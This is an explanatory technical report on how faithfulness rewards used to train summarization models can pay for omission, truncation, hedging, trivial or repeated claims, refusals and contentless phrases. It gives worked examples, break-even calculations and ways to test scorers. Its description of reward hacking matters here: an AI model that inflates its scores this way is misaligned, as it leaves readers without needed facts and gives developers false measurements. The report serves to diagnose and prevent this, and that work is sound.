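# Omission, brevity and hedging when models are trained on faithfulness rewards

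## What a faithfulness reward checks and what it ignores

A text is faithful if its source supports everything it asserts. A faithfulness reward is a score that developers use to train a language model to write summaries or other texts based on a given document. A scoring program, usually also a language model, compares the text with the document and gives a high score when the document supports the text. Factuality is a related property, which means agreement with the world or with search results, but researchers often use the two terms loosely.

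Faithfulness concerns only what a text says, so a faithful text can still leave out a fact its reader needs. This becomes a problem when a model is trained on the faithfulness score, because the model can raise its score by writing less, stopping early or staying vague.

### Why summarizers add unsupported details

Abstractive summarization condenses a document in new words, whereas extractive summarization copies sentences from it. New wording makes for better summaries, but it also means a summary can include information that isn't in the document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) ran four neural summarizers on 500 BBC articles and asked annotators to mark every unsupported stretch of text. Between 73% and 79% of the one-sentence summaries contained at least one. The summarizers occasionally garbled the article's own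 material, such as by turning a mayoral candidate into a former mayor, but far more often they added something from outside the article, such as a wrong first name.

Maynez and colleagues attributed this partly to the training objective. The models learned to predict human-written reference summaries word by word, and that objective penalizes a plausible wrong word only slightly. The references were also a problem. The dataset uses each article's opening sentence as the "summary" and the rest as the "document", so the opening often contains facts that the rest never repeats. Only 23.1% of the references were faithful, and a model that imitates them well will learn to add information that isn't in the document.

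*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models would make some errors even if their training text had none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Later training fails to stop models from guessing, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Their main examples involve recall from memory, but they also apply the argument to models that retrieve documents.

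The problem remained at the end of 2025. That December, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best model scored 74.2% on its document-grounding test. The test is strict, since a response fails if it makes one unsupported claim or evades the request, but developers still had a reason to want a reward for faithfulness.

### Two families of scorer

The simpler kind of scorer judges the whole summary at once. A source entails a summary if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the summary. An entailment scorer, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that estimates the probability that the source entails the summary. It needs no reference summary, and it agrees with human judgement better than the older method of counting the words that a summary shares with a reference. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment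 scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings of faithfulness, against at most 0.20 for word overlap. However, a single score for the whole summary doesn't show which detail is unsupported.

The other family scores a text claim by claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into claims, meaning short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each claim against a knowledge source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports. Scoring whole sentences would be too coarse, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the paper's data mixed supported and unsupported material. The paper checked biographies against Wikipedia, which tests factuality, but the same procedure measures faithfulness when the knowledge source is the document to summarize. Every claim carries equal weight, so in an obituary the cause of death counts as much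 as the name of the primary school.

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a variant in which one model writes questions about the summary and another answers them twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score measures how well the two sets of answers match.

All of these methods take claims or questions from the summary and check them against the source, so they never check facts that the summary omits. Wang and colleagues explain that questions drawn from the summary test its accuracy, while questions drawn from the source would test the choice of content. Min and colleagues warn that a text with fewer facts may score higher.

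The evidence so far suggests that a capable general-purpose model, simply told to look for problems, often misses omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, corrected clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations, made copies with one known error each, and tested whether language-model judges scored each damaged copy below the intact note. Across eight judge designs, the judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%. This is a preprint from a company that sells evaluation tools, and clinical notes are a special kind of text, but the difference is very large. The researchers suggest it arises because an omission leaves no text for the judge to point at.

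### Precision and coverage

Precision is the share of a text's claims that the source supports, or S/T if the source supports S of the text's T claims. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of the source's important content, or of the content the question calls for, that the text conveys. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) defines the same idea as the share of relevant facts that an output includes.

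An invented news item shows how far the two can diverge:

> Marlow Bay council closed the Harbour Street bridge on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two of its six main girders. The council expects repairs to take five months and cost £3.2 million. Buses 4 and 9 will use Quay Road until the bridge reopens. The bridge opened in 1961, and about 14,000 vehicles cross it on a normal day.

Suppose an editor thinks five facts matter here: the closure, the cracks, the repair time, the repair cost and the bus diversion. Four summaries might then compare as follows.

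| Summary | Text | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Marlow Bay council closed the Harbour Street bridge on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two main girders. It expects repairs to take five months and cost £3.2 million. Buses 4 and 9 will use Quay Road meanwhile. | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Main point omitted | The Harbour Street bridge opened in 1961, and about 14,000 vehicles cross it on a normal day. | 2/2 | 0/5 |
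| Cut short | Marlow Bay council closed the Harbour Street bridge on Tuesday. | 1/1 | 1/5 |
| Hedged | The Harbour Street bridge may have a structural fault, and repairs could take several months. | 2/2 | 0/5 |

All four have perfect precision, and the source entails each one as a whole, so an ideal scorer from either family would give them all the maximum score. Only the first would help someone who drives to work over the bridge.

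Omission means leaving out supported content that a good summary would include. The second summary takes up the space with filler claims, which are supported but trivial. The third shows truncation, where the output ends before its content is complete. The fourth uses hedges, words such as "may" and "could" that weaken the commitment to a claim, and generalisation, which replaces a specific description with a broader one ("a structural fault"). A lenient grader might give it partial credit for the cracks and the repairs. Entailment allows "may", because if the bridge has a fault, then it may have one. A strict reader might still complain that the word misreports a fault the source presents as certain.

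Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell and the response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report fully supports this response, but the response doesn't say what the challenges were. Their benchmark therefore first disqualifies responses that fail to address the request, then counts how many of the rest are faithful.

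Precision and coverage also diverge in measurements of real models. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, asked six models to explain decisions in Formula 1 races, where timing data yields a full list of the relevant facts. In Portuguese, the most precise model covered only 46% of those facts and came last when precision and coverage counted equally. But that model led on precision by only 0.001 (0.887 against 0.886), and it had the best coverage of all six in English. On the image questions in the FACTS suite, Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in more of its responses than GPT-5 did (68.4% against 59.9%) but avoided contradictions in fewer (57.3% against 64.7%).

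Precision is much easier to compute than coverage, which partly explains its popularity. Coverage requires a list of what matters, and people and models disagree about that. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same clinical details without instructions, agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 with a written rubric, though the graders were different and the set of details was larger.

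### From measuring to training

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a summary by choosing each next word at random according to its own probabilities, so one article yields different summaries on different tries. The scorer gives each summary a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring texts more likely and lower-scoring texts less likely. This cycle repeats over many articles. Nobody has to write reference summaries for this stage, which is much of its appeal. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained summarizers this way on an entailment score in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, and warned from the outset that such a reward alone could lead to less informative summaries.

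When a scorer is used only for evaluation, ignoring omissions does limited harm. The system being scored was not tuned to the scorer, so its omissions have other causes, and the worst outcome is usually an unfair ranking. In the FACTS suite's test of factual questions, for example, GPT-5 mini declined about two thirds of the questions and answered 16.0% correctly, while GPT-5.1 answered 43.2% correctly. If only attempted questions are counted, GPT-5 mini ranks slightly higher, at 49.6% against 48.7%. Readers can correct for this if they see both sets of scores.

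Training removes this safeguard. The algorithm receives only the score, and it reinforces whatever the high-scoring texts have in common. If the model samples eight summaries of the bridge story and the two shortest happen to score best, brevity becomes more likely along with accuracy. The model's summaries of the next article then start out slightly shorter, and the shorter ones again contain fewer claims that could be wrong. None of this requires intent on the model's part. It is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

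Whether a model learns to give specific or vague answers depends on how it is graded. Kalai and colleagues describe exams that reward bluffing, where a student who is unsure of a date does better to answer "September 30" than "Sometime in autumn". A reward for precision alone, meaning the share of claims that are correct, favors the vaguer answer because far more dates would make it true.

A summary can also score well by copying. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence, and the question-based score of Wang and colleagues reaches its maximum when the summary is a copy of the entire source.

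### Legitimate shortening and the exploit

A drop in length is not a bad sign in itself, because a summarizer that used to invent details should produce shorter texts once it stops. Suppose the model's first attempt at the bridge story is the complete summary above plus the false claim that a lorry had struck the bridge. Precision is 5/6. Deleting the false claim raises precision to 5/5 without reducing coverage, which is the kind of shortening the reward is meant to produce.

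If the model instead deletes the cracks from a draft without the lorry, precision stays perfect while coverage falls from 5/5 to 4/5. This removal of a true and important detail is the exploit. It can raise the reward only if the scorer or the model makes mistakes, and both do. A scorer may mark a correct claim as unsupported because its wording strays from the source. A model might state the cause of a closure correctly in only nine stories out of ten. If its summaries contain five claims and are otherwise correct, average precision is 0.98 when it always includes the cause and 1.00 when it always leaves it out, so training favours leaving it out. That habit is legitimate shortening in the one story where the cause would have been false, and the exploit in the other nine, where readers lose a true detail.

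Some deletions are hard to classify. One of the articles that Maynez and colleagues studied never gave the year of the London mayoral election it described, yet the journalist's summary and one model's summary both correctly gave it as 2016. A faithfulness reward encourages a model to delete the year, so the reader loses a correct fact. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much unsupported content is true and can supply useful background. Whether to keep such content depends on the summary's purpose. A news digest can include the year of an election, but a clinical note should contain only what the consultation established.

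Some omissions are harmless. Fox and colleagues note that a concise clinical note can properly leave out things that came up in the consultation, and a summary can drop the bridge's opening date without harming anyone. Average output length and the faithfulness score can change in the same way whether a model has stopped inventing lorries or stopped mentioning real cracks. Telling these cases apart requires checking each deleted detail against the source.

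## Working out what the reward pays for

Before training, a developer can predict much of what a faithfulness reward will encourage by working out when one more claim would raise the score. This depends on the claim's support probability p, the chance that the scorer will mark it as supported. In news stories like the one about the Harbour Street bridge, a model might report the closure correctly 98 times in 100 but the length of the repairs only half the time. Because the reward depends only on the scorer's verdict, p reflects the scorer's mistakes as well as the model's.

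The choice of evidence also changes p. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked the same biographies against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. For the models that wrote long answers, precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia.

Each reward formula has a break-even value of p. Training favours adding a claim if its p is above that value and leaving it out if its p is below, however much the claim matters to a reader. The break-even values and worked examples that follow are this report's own calculations from the published formulas, except for one value for refusals that Amatya and colleagues derived.

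### Break-even values for four rewards

The entailment reward of Roit and colleagues is zero until the summary's last token, when it equals the logarithm of the scorer's estimate of the probability that the article entails the whole summary. If the claims are independent, that probability is the product of the claims' individual probabilities, p, so the reward is the sum of their logarithms. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so an extra claim lowers the reward unless its p is 1, and no claim can raise it. A claim with p = 0.98 lowers the reward by 0.02, and a claim with p = 0.50 lowers it by 0.69.

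With an ideal scorer, adding a claim to a summary would never raise the reward, because two statements can't both be true more often than one of them is. Whether the claims are independent affects only how much the reward falls. On its own, the reward therefore favours the shortest summary the model can write, but Roit and colleagues combined it with a penalty for moving away from the anchor model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

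Let T be the number of claims in a text and S the expected number that are supported, which is the sum of each claim's probability p of being supported. Mean precision is S/T. Adding a claim changes the score to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is higher only if p is greater than S/T. The highest-scoring text therefore contains only the claim with the highest p. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) warns that a model could score very well by giving only the statement it is most confident about.

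Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, explain the same problem by noting that one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty without an error, though both would have perfect precision. This holds for perfect scores but not quite for average ones. If each claim is correct with probability p = 0.98, a text with fifty claims has only a 36% chance of containing no error, but its expected precision is 0.98, the same as for a single claim. Mean precision rewards brevity because claims differ in reliability and a model can raise its score by omitting the less reliable ones. These often come late in a text. Min and colleagues found that precision was markedly lower towards the end of a biography for all three systems they studied, probably because the later facts are more obscure and build on earlier mistakes.

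Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a smoothed version, S/(T + 1), which avoids division by zero when a text contains no claims. The extra 1 acts like one false claim added to every text, which lowers the scores of short texts most. At a precision of 80%, a one-claim text scores 0.40, a five-claim text 0.67 and a thirty-claim text 0.77. An additional claim raises the reward if p is greater than the current score, S/(T + 1). For the thirty-claim text, that threshold is 0.77, compared with 0.80 under plain precision, so smoothing discourages very short answers but does little to stop a long one from losing a few details.

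The fourth formula, F1@K, combines precision with a rough measure of coverage. It assumes that a complete answer contains K supported claims and takes the harmonic mean of precision and S/K, with S/K capped at 1. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses it to score factuality, checking claims against Google results. While S is below K, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K), and an extra claim raises the expected score if p is greater than S/(T + K), which is half the current score. Since the score can't exceed 1, this break-even value is never above 0.5, so adding a claim that is more likely right than wrong always raises the expected score, and adding one that is more likely wrong often does too.

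Once S passes K, the coverage part stays at 1 and only precision can change the score. The break-even value then jumps to the current precision. K therefore works as a target for the number of supported claims, and the rule for adding another claim is stricter above K than below it.

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the models' responses for a given type of prompt, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which will usually be smaller. Either way, K depends on which models are in the pool. When Amatya and colleagues rescored one model's unchanged biographies, its F1 fell from 0.442 at K = 5 to 0.331 at K = 29. A developer who uses F1@K as a reward should fix K in advance, based on the length of answer that readers need.

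The coverage term also needs checking in the code. Huang and Chen write it as T/K, which counts all claims instead of only supported ones. This may be a notation error, but a reward implemented this way would give coverage credit for false claims. In the five-claim example below, the last claim would then be worth adding at any p above about 0.09, compared with 0.39 under Song and colleagues' version.

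### A five-claim example

Suppose a model summarizing stories like the bridge closure can include five claims: the closure itself (p = 0.98), the cause (0.95), the bus diversion (0.90), the repair cost (0.70) and the repair time (0.50). The table adds them in that order, with K = 5.

| Claims included | Log-probability that all are entailed | Mean precision, S/T | Smoothed precision, S/(T + 1) | F1@5 |
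|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure only | −0.020 | 0.980 | 0.490 | 0.327 |
| + cause | −0.071 | 0.965 | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| + bus diversion | −0.177 | 0.943 | 0.7075 | 0.7075 |
| + repair cost | −0.534 | 0.883 | 0.706 | 0.784 |
| + repair time | −1.227 | 0.806 | 0.672 | 0.806 |

The entailment reward and mean precision are highest for the closure claim alone. Smoothed precision peaks at three claims, because the repair cost claim scores 0.70, below the 0.7075 needed to raise it further. F1 is highest with all five claims.

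This doesn't make F1 the right choice for every purpose. The five-claim summary contains 0.97 unsupported claims on average, compared with 0.17 for the three-claim summary. The longer summary tells readers when the bridge will reopen, but that answer is wrong half the time. The result also depends on K, because with K = 3, F1 would be highest for a summary that stops after the bus diversion.

A developer can change these incentives by separately rewarding detail, measured by the number of supported claims, S. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add λ·log(1 + S) to smoothed precision, where λ is a weight the developer sets, plus a bonus if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. If the bonus stays the same, the repair cost becomes worth including when λ is 0.1, but the repair time doesn't until λ reaches about a third. According to Amatya and colleagues, the released configuration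 sets λ to zero, so it helps to check a published reward's settings as well as its formula before reusing it.

All of this assumes that adding one claim doesn't change the p values of the others, which is often untrue of real texts. A model that gets the repair time wrong may then give a wrong reopening date, in which case including the repair time lowers the reward by more than you would expect from its own p alone. Min and colleagues saw such dependence in biographies, where some facts made sense only if an earlier, unsupported one was true.

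The calculations also put expected values into the formulas. For mean and smoothed precision, this gives the exact average score if the number of claims is fixed. For F1@K, it does so only while the text has no more than K claims. If the model adds a sixth claim with p = 0.45, the F1 calculated from expected values rises from 0.806 to 0.815. Averaging over the possible outcomes instead shows a slight fall to 0.803, because in the 13% of texts where all six claims are supported, the sixth adds nothing to coverage.

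### Why weaker claims are safer

A model can also keep an unreliable claim and make it vaguer. Suppose it replaces a statement that repairs will take five months with "repairs could take several months", and p rises from 0.50 to 0.95. Mean precision and F1@5 both rise from 0.806 to 0.896. Smoothed precision rises from 0.672 to 0.747, and the entailment reward from −1.23 to −0.58. The summary still contains five claims, so a reward that counts claims doesn't prevent this. Replacing the repair time with filler, such as the statement that the bridge carries traffic (p = 0.99), raises mean precision and F1@5 slightly more, to 0.904.

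*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) explains the logic behind this with possible worlds, the different ways things might be. A claim rules out some of them, a less specific claim rules out fewer, and declining to answer rules out none. For example, "five months" rules out every world in which the repairs take four or six, while "several months" allows both.

A source supports a claim if the claim is true in every situation consistent with the source. If a stronger claim implies a weaker one, any source that supports the stronger claim also supports the weaker one, but a source can support only the weaker one. An ideal scorer would therefore never give the weaker claim a lower p, and would often give it a higher one.

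A model can weaken a claim in stages. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. The claim loses first the year, then the mission, and finally says only that he was a pilot. Each version is at least as likely to be true as the one before, but less informative. The paper also reports that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements can reach a precision above 80% while conveying almost no information.

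Repetition especially helps a model under F1@K. With K = 10, the original five claims about the bridge score 0.537. If the model restates the closure five more times in different words and the scorer counts each version, F1 rises to 0.893. An extraction program can inflate the score in a similar way by splitting one statement into overlapping claims. Song and colleagues found that an earlier scorer turned one description of Longwood House into four claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place".

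F1@K can even reward contradictory guesses. If exactly one of three dates is right and a model can't identify which, stating all three guarantees one supported claim. Their average p is one third, so including all three raises F1 whenever the current score is below two thirds and S is comfortably below K. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues discuss the same strategy with a coin toss, where a model that claims both heads and tails would normally get half credit.

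Real scorers don't always give the weaker claim a higher score. The entailment models many of them use can be overly sensitive to wording, as Jiang, Liu and Van Durme note, so a vaguer paraphrase may score worse. Many automatic metrics also reject answers less specific than the reference. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme had to change their evaluation prompt so it wouldn't penalize general answers.

Some claims are too vague to check. Human annotators working with Song and colleagues could not confirm that a certain journal had published "a systematic review" on nicotine in 2019, because the claim didn't identify the review. They marked it inconclusive, and the scorer treats inconclusive claims as unsupported, so being less specific lowered the score in this case.

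VeriScore may also extract no claims from a vague sentence, because it extracts only verifiable claims. The sentence then adds to neither S nor T, just as if it had been deleted. In the bridge example, making the repair time too vague to extract would raise mean precision from 0.806 to 0.883 but lower F1@5 from 0.806 to 0.784.

These departures probably limit how vague a model can become before it stops gaining reward, but they still allow plenty of vagueness. "Several months" is still a checkable claim, and most scorers would accept it. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) proposes a method for making each claim only as specific as the evidence allows. It cautions that such methods could make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone", and recommends reporting how specific the answers remain alongside the share of claims that the evidence supports.

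### Empty outputs and refusals

A text without claims has a mean precision of 0/0, so the developer has to decide what score it gets. Published measures differ on this. The choice can matter a great deal in training, because a refusal is very easy for a model to produce.

Min and colleagues average precision over only the prompts that a model answers, which leaves refusals out of the score. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of their biography prompts and InstructGPT 99.5%, and they presume that refusing improved ChatGPT's precision. The gain could be large, because ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. A model with 80% precision on famous people and 16% on an equal number of obscure people would average 48%, and it could raise that to 80% by declining every question about the obscure ones.

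Other measures count an empty output as a success. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that removes doubtful claims from finished answers. The usual measure is the share of outputs in which every remaining claim is factual, and by convention an empty output passes. Suppose the filter empties 40 answers out of 100 and 45 of the other 60 are fully factual. The usual measure gives 85%, although only 75% of the non-empty answers are fully factual. The paper therefore proposes reporting the share of outputs that aren't empty (60% in this case) and calculating factuality over those alone.

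An ideal entailment scorer would likewise give an empty summary the highest reward, a log-probability of zero, because a text that asserts nothing can't be wrong. Real scorers are harder to predict. Roit and colleagues note that theirs is meant for grammatical text, which an empty string isn't.

F1@K, by contrast, is zero when a response has no supported claims. Song and colleagues defined it that way, and *Only Say What You Know* still does in 2026. Smoothed precision is also zero for an empty text, and a first claim raises it to p/2. Under either rule, a refusal scores no higher than an entirely false answer, so a model that knows nothing about a subject loses nothing by guessing. This is usually acceptable in summarization, where the source is available and an empty summary is a failure. It is more troubling when a model answers from memory or when the supplied documents don't contain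 the answer.

The convention for scoring responses that contain no claims can greatly change the result of an evaluation. Amatya and colleagues tested one model that training had led to answer many prompts with a single word, often giving the scorer no claim to extract. Its precision on a set of general instructions was 0.101 when responses without claims counted as zero and 0.781 when the average excluded them.

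Some rewards score refusals separately. KnowRL, a method for training models on factual questions with short answers, includes a term that gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. Amatya and colleagues calculate that if a model has probability p of answering correctly, its expected score for an attempt is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is less than the score for refusing whenever p is below two thirds. This term therefore favours refusing all such questions, which could be nearly every question in a hard set.

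The same calculation works for other values. If a correct answer scores a, a wrong one scores −b and a refusal scores c, refusing has the higher expected reward when p is below (b + c)/(a + b). Lowering KnowRL's refusal score from 1 to 0 would move the break-even value from two thirds to one third. A developer can choose the level of confidence at which the model should answer and set c to match. Running an empty string, a polite refusal and a one-word answer through the actual scoring code before training is also worthwhile, since the code may treat the three differently.

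## Testing the scorer and measuring lost content

Break-even values show which behavior a reward favors when its scorer works as expected, but real scorers have quirks that only testing will uncover. Before training, a developer should therefore damage good summaries on purpose and see how their scores change. The developer should also choose a measure of lost content by then, because the reward won't show the loss.

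### Editing summaries and rescoring them

The test needs perhaps 200 summaries that people have checked against their sources. The developer damages each one in a known way, scores both versions, and calculates how often the damaged version scores at least as high as the original. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on that share is about seven percentage points. Pairs are useful because training also compares texts about the same article.

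Some of the summaries should contain an error, because the precision of a flawless summary is already perfect and can't rise. The invented examples below start from the complete bridge summary with the false lorry claim added at the end. They show the precision a perfectly accurate scorer would report.

| Edit | What changes | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Five true claims, then the lorry | 5/6 (0.83) | 5/5 |
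| Correct the error | The lorry goes | 5/5 (1.00) | 5/5 |
| Delete the main point | The closure goes | 4/5 (0.80) | 4/5 |
| Cut in half | Only the closure, the cracks and the repair time remain | 3/3 (1.00) | 3/5 |
| Generalise details | "Several months" and "millions of pounds" replace the figures | 5/6 (0.83) | 3/5 |
| Add a hedge | A lorry "may" have struck the bridge | 5/6, or 6/6 if the scorer accepts "may" | 5/5 |
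| Add trivial truths | The bridge has girders, and vehicles use it | 7/8 (0.88) | 5/5 |

Cutting the text in half raises the score as much as correcting it, because the false claim came last. Deleting the closure lowers precision slightly, so if a real scorer raises the score instead, it has probably misjudged the closure. The gain from correcting the error is a useful baseline for the other edits. If adding two trivial truths raises the score almost as much, a model has little reason to learn the correction. A plain paraphrase is worth adding as a control, since it should leave the score unchanged.

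Labelled texts can also be used to measure how many errors a scorer misses. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each of three judge models, using 402 human-labelled responses, most of which were fully grounded in their documents. With one prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 85% accurate even though it passed 89% of the ungrounded responses. The prompts they chose performed more evenly on grounded and ungrounded responses, but still let 32% to 56% of the ungrounded ones through. Those judges date from 2024, and the later FACTS suite uses improved ones, but overall accuracy will always make a lenient scorer look better than it is when most of the test texts are good.

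### Trivial and repeated claims

Trivial truths can inflate a claim-by-claim score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and have perfect factual precision. To test whether models could learn to exploit this, they wrote a few bad biographies by hand, had Mistral-7B-Instruct produce more in the same style, and fine-tuned both Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results. One set of biographies contained only obvious facts, and the other mostly restated a single easy fact in different words.

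Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 54.0% on FActScore, compared with 83.0% for those made up of obvious facts and 78.0% for repetitive ones. Even GPT-2 scored 82.2% with obvious facts, but it scored only 35.4% with repetition, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

Their remedy, Core, filters the claims between extraction and checking. The developer, or a language model, lists statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X exists". An entailment model estimates the probability of each extracted claim given those statements, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. A claim with a probability of 0.5 weighs 0.69, and one at 0.01 weighs 4.6. Core drops claims that the list already implies.

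Core picks the set of remaining claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another and a fixed share of claims follow from their source sentences. The first condition removes repetition, and the second guards against faulty extraction. Precision then covers only the chosen claims. The same rule also handles contradictory guesses like those about the coin toss, because Core keeps only the combined claim that the coin landed both ways, which scores zero.

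Core ranked Mistral's biographies in a sensible order, with the ordinary ones scoring 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's obvious biographies fell below 1%. In another experiment, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues made about half the supported claims in ordinary biographies false and then appended trivial sentences. The corrupted text outscored the clean text on plain FActScore after fewer than ten such sentences were added, but it never did with Core.

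The filter can also change the scores of honest answers. On medical questions, Core lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3% when the scorer checked claims against search results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had no human ratings to show which score was more accurate, and they warn that Core's accuracy depends on the entailment models it uses.

Core also measures surprise, which differs from importance. The claim that the Harbour Street bridge opened in 1961 is quite surprising to someone who knows only that the structure is a bridge, so it would probably pass the filter even though few readers need it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues allow for an extra relevance check that could remove such claims, but neither filter addresses omission.

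### Phrases with no content

Some scorers reward text that makes no claim about the subject. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six scorers: QuestEval, which asks and answers questions; SummaC-Conv, which scores entailment; UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models trained for evaluation; and ChatGPT-DA, a prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini for a score. They derived the phrase "the document discusses" from word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each scorer rated highest. They also wrote a sentence saying that the summary agrees with the document.

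The metrics scored each phrase twice, once in place of the summary and once added to its end. Phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. The gains were often larger than the difference between summaries from small models and summaries from much stronger ones. ChatGPT-DA's scores barely changed.

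Their published examples, which they describe as cherry-picked, suggest that some of the inflation comes from averaging over sentences. MiniCheck gave an unsupported sentence about water 0.005, the added assertion alone 0.98, and the two together 0.49, which is their average. One UniEval example fits the same pattern, but AlignScore gave a sentence about the PlayStation 4 0.76 with the assertion attached, when the average of the two parts would be 0.63. Leaving sentences without a checkable claim out of the score would remove only the inflation that comes from averaging.

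Two of Ramprasad and Wallace's other edits also belong in a developer's test. When they added an irrelevant but accurate source sentence to a summary containing an error, most of the metrics raised its score disproportionately, often by as much as for a real correction. QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA were the exceptions, but QuestEval also failed to respond to the corrections, so its stability is little reason to use it. They also report that qualifying phrases can inflate scores from the specialized metrics, for example a statement that the summary is one possible understanding and that interpretations may differ.

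When a document had been rewritten to contradict well-known facts, ChatGPT-DA sometimes scored a summary that was true in the world above one that matched the document. This happened in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the document was accurate. A developer can check for this by changing a name or a date in the source and seeing whether the scores change accordingly.

All these results describe older scorers, and the retests so far are only partial. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) applied seven supposedly harmless edits to summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers. They used a newer, larger version of MiniCheck, and its scores hardly changed except when a sentence used negation to express the same meaning. AlignScore dropped sharply on paraphrased and shortened legal summaries. The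 study included irrelevant source sentences but didn't retest the contentless phrases, so it can't show whether the newer MiniCheck still rewards them.

That gap matters because the model is still in use. *PrefixNLI* (2025) calls it the state of the art for the task and scores faithfulness by the share of sentences the model accepts. Prompted judges can have the same weakness written into their instructions. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells the judge to label a pure connective such as "In summary," as faithful with low confidence, but its output format allows only a 0 or a 1. If a developer scored a summary by the share of sentences judged faithful, adding one empty connective would raise its score from 4/5 to 5/6.

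In their long-document tests, Mujahid and colleagues also sorted summary sentences by how closely they resembled the source as a whole, assuming that sentences with a broad resemblance were more general. Most metrics scored the more general sentences lower for court judgments and stories, but several metrics scored them higher for answers drawn from many scientific papers. They didn't have people check the sentences, so some of the low scores may have been deserved. Still, whether a scorer favours vague wording seems to depend on the kind of document, so a developer should test the scorer on the documents the model will summarize.

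Summaries shortened to test a scorer can lose content they were meant to keep. Mujahid and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each summary more concise without omitting anything. In one published example, the original describes prisoners in a room lit by two torches, with only rotten grass mats to sit on, and the concise version drops both the torches and the mats. The automatic check looked for contradictions between the two versions, so it couldn't catch omissions. Someone has to read the edited summaries to confirm that each edit removed only what it was meant to remove.

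### Measures of lost content

Output length is the easiest measure to compute and is worth recording from the first training step, but it is a poor measure of content. The bridge summary that gives only the opening date and the traffic figure has 17 words and covers none of the five important facts, while the one cut short after the closure has 10 words and covers one. Average length can also stay the same when a model starts to truncate some outputs and pad others.

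Detail level, S, ignores empty phrases if the extraction program does, but it still counts filler and repetition. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues note that more facts don't always mean better recall, even when none are duplicated. S is comparable only between outputs processed by the same extraction program.

The recall term in F1@K, S/K, divides the number of supported claims by a fixed K. Any K supported claims give a recall of 1, whether or not they answer the question. The same K applies to every text of a given type, so a short notice with only three facts can look incomplete, while a long report can lose half its content and still score 1.

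Checking a summary against a list of key facts comes closer to measuring whether it left out something important, because someone first decides what the summary should contain. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) defines a key fact as a short sentence that conveys one key piece of information and names at most two or three entities. A language model receives the list and the summary, identifies which key facts a reader could infer from the summary, and records which sentences convey them. Completeness is the share of key facts conveyed. Conciseness is the share of sentences that convey at least one key fact, so it falls when a model adds filler sentences. In the paper's worked example, the summary conveys three of four key facts, so its completeness is 75%, and two of its three sentences convey them, so its conciseness is about 67%.

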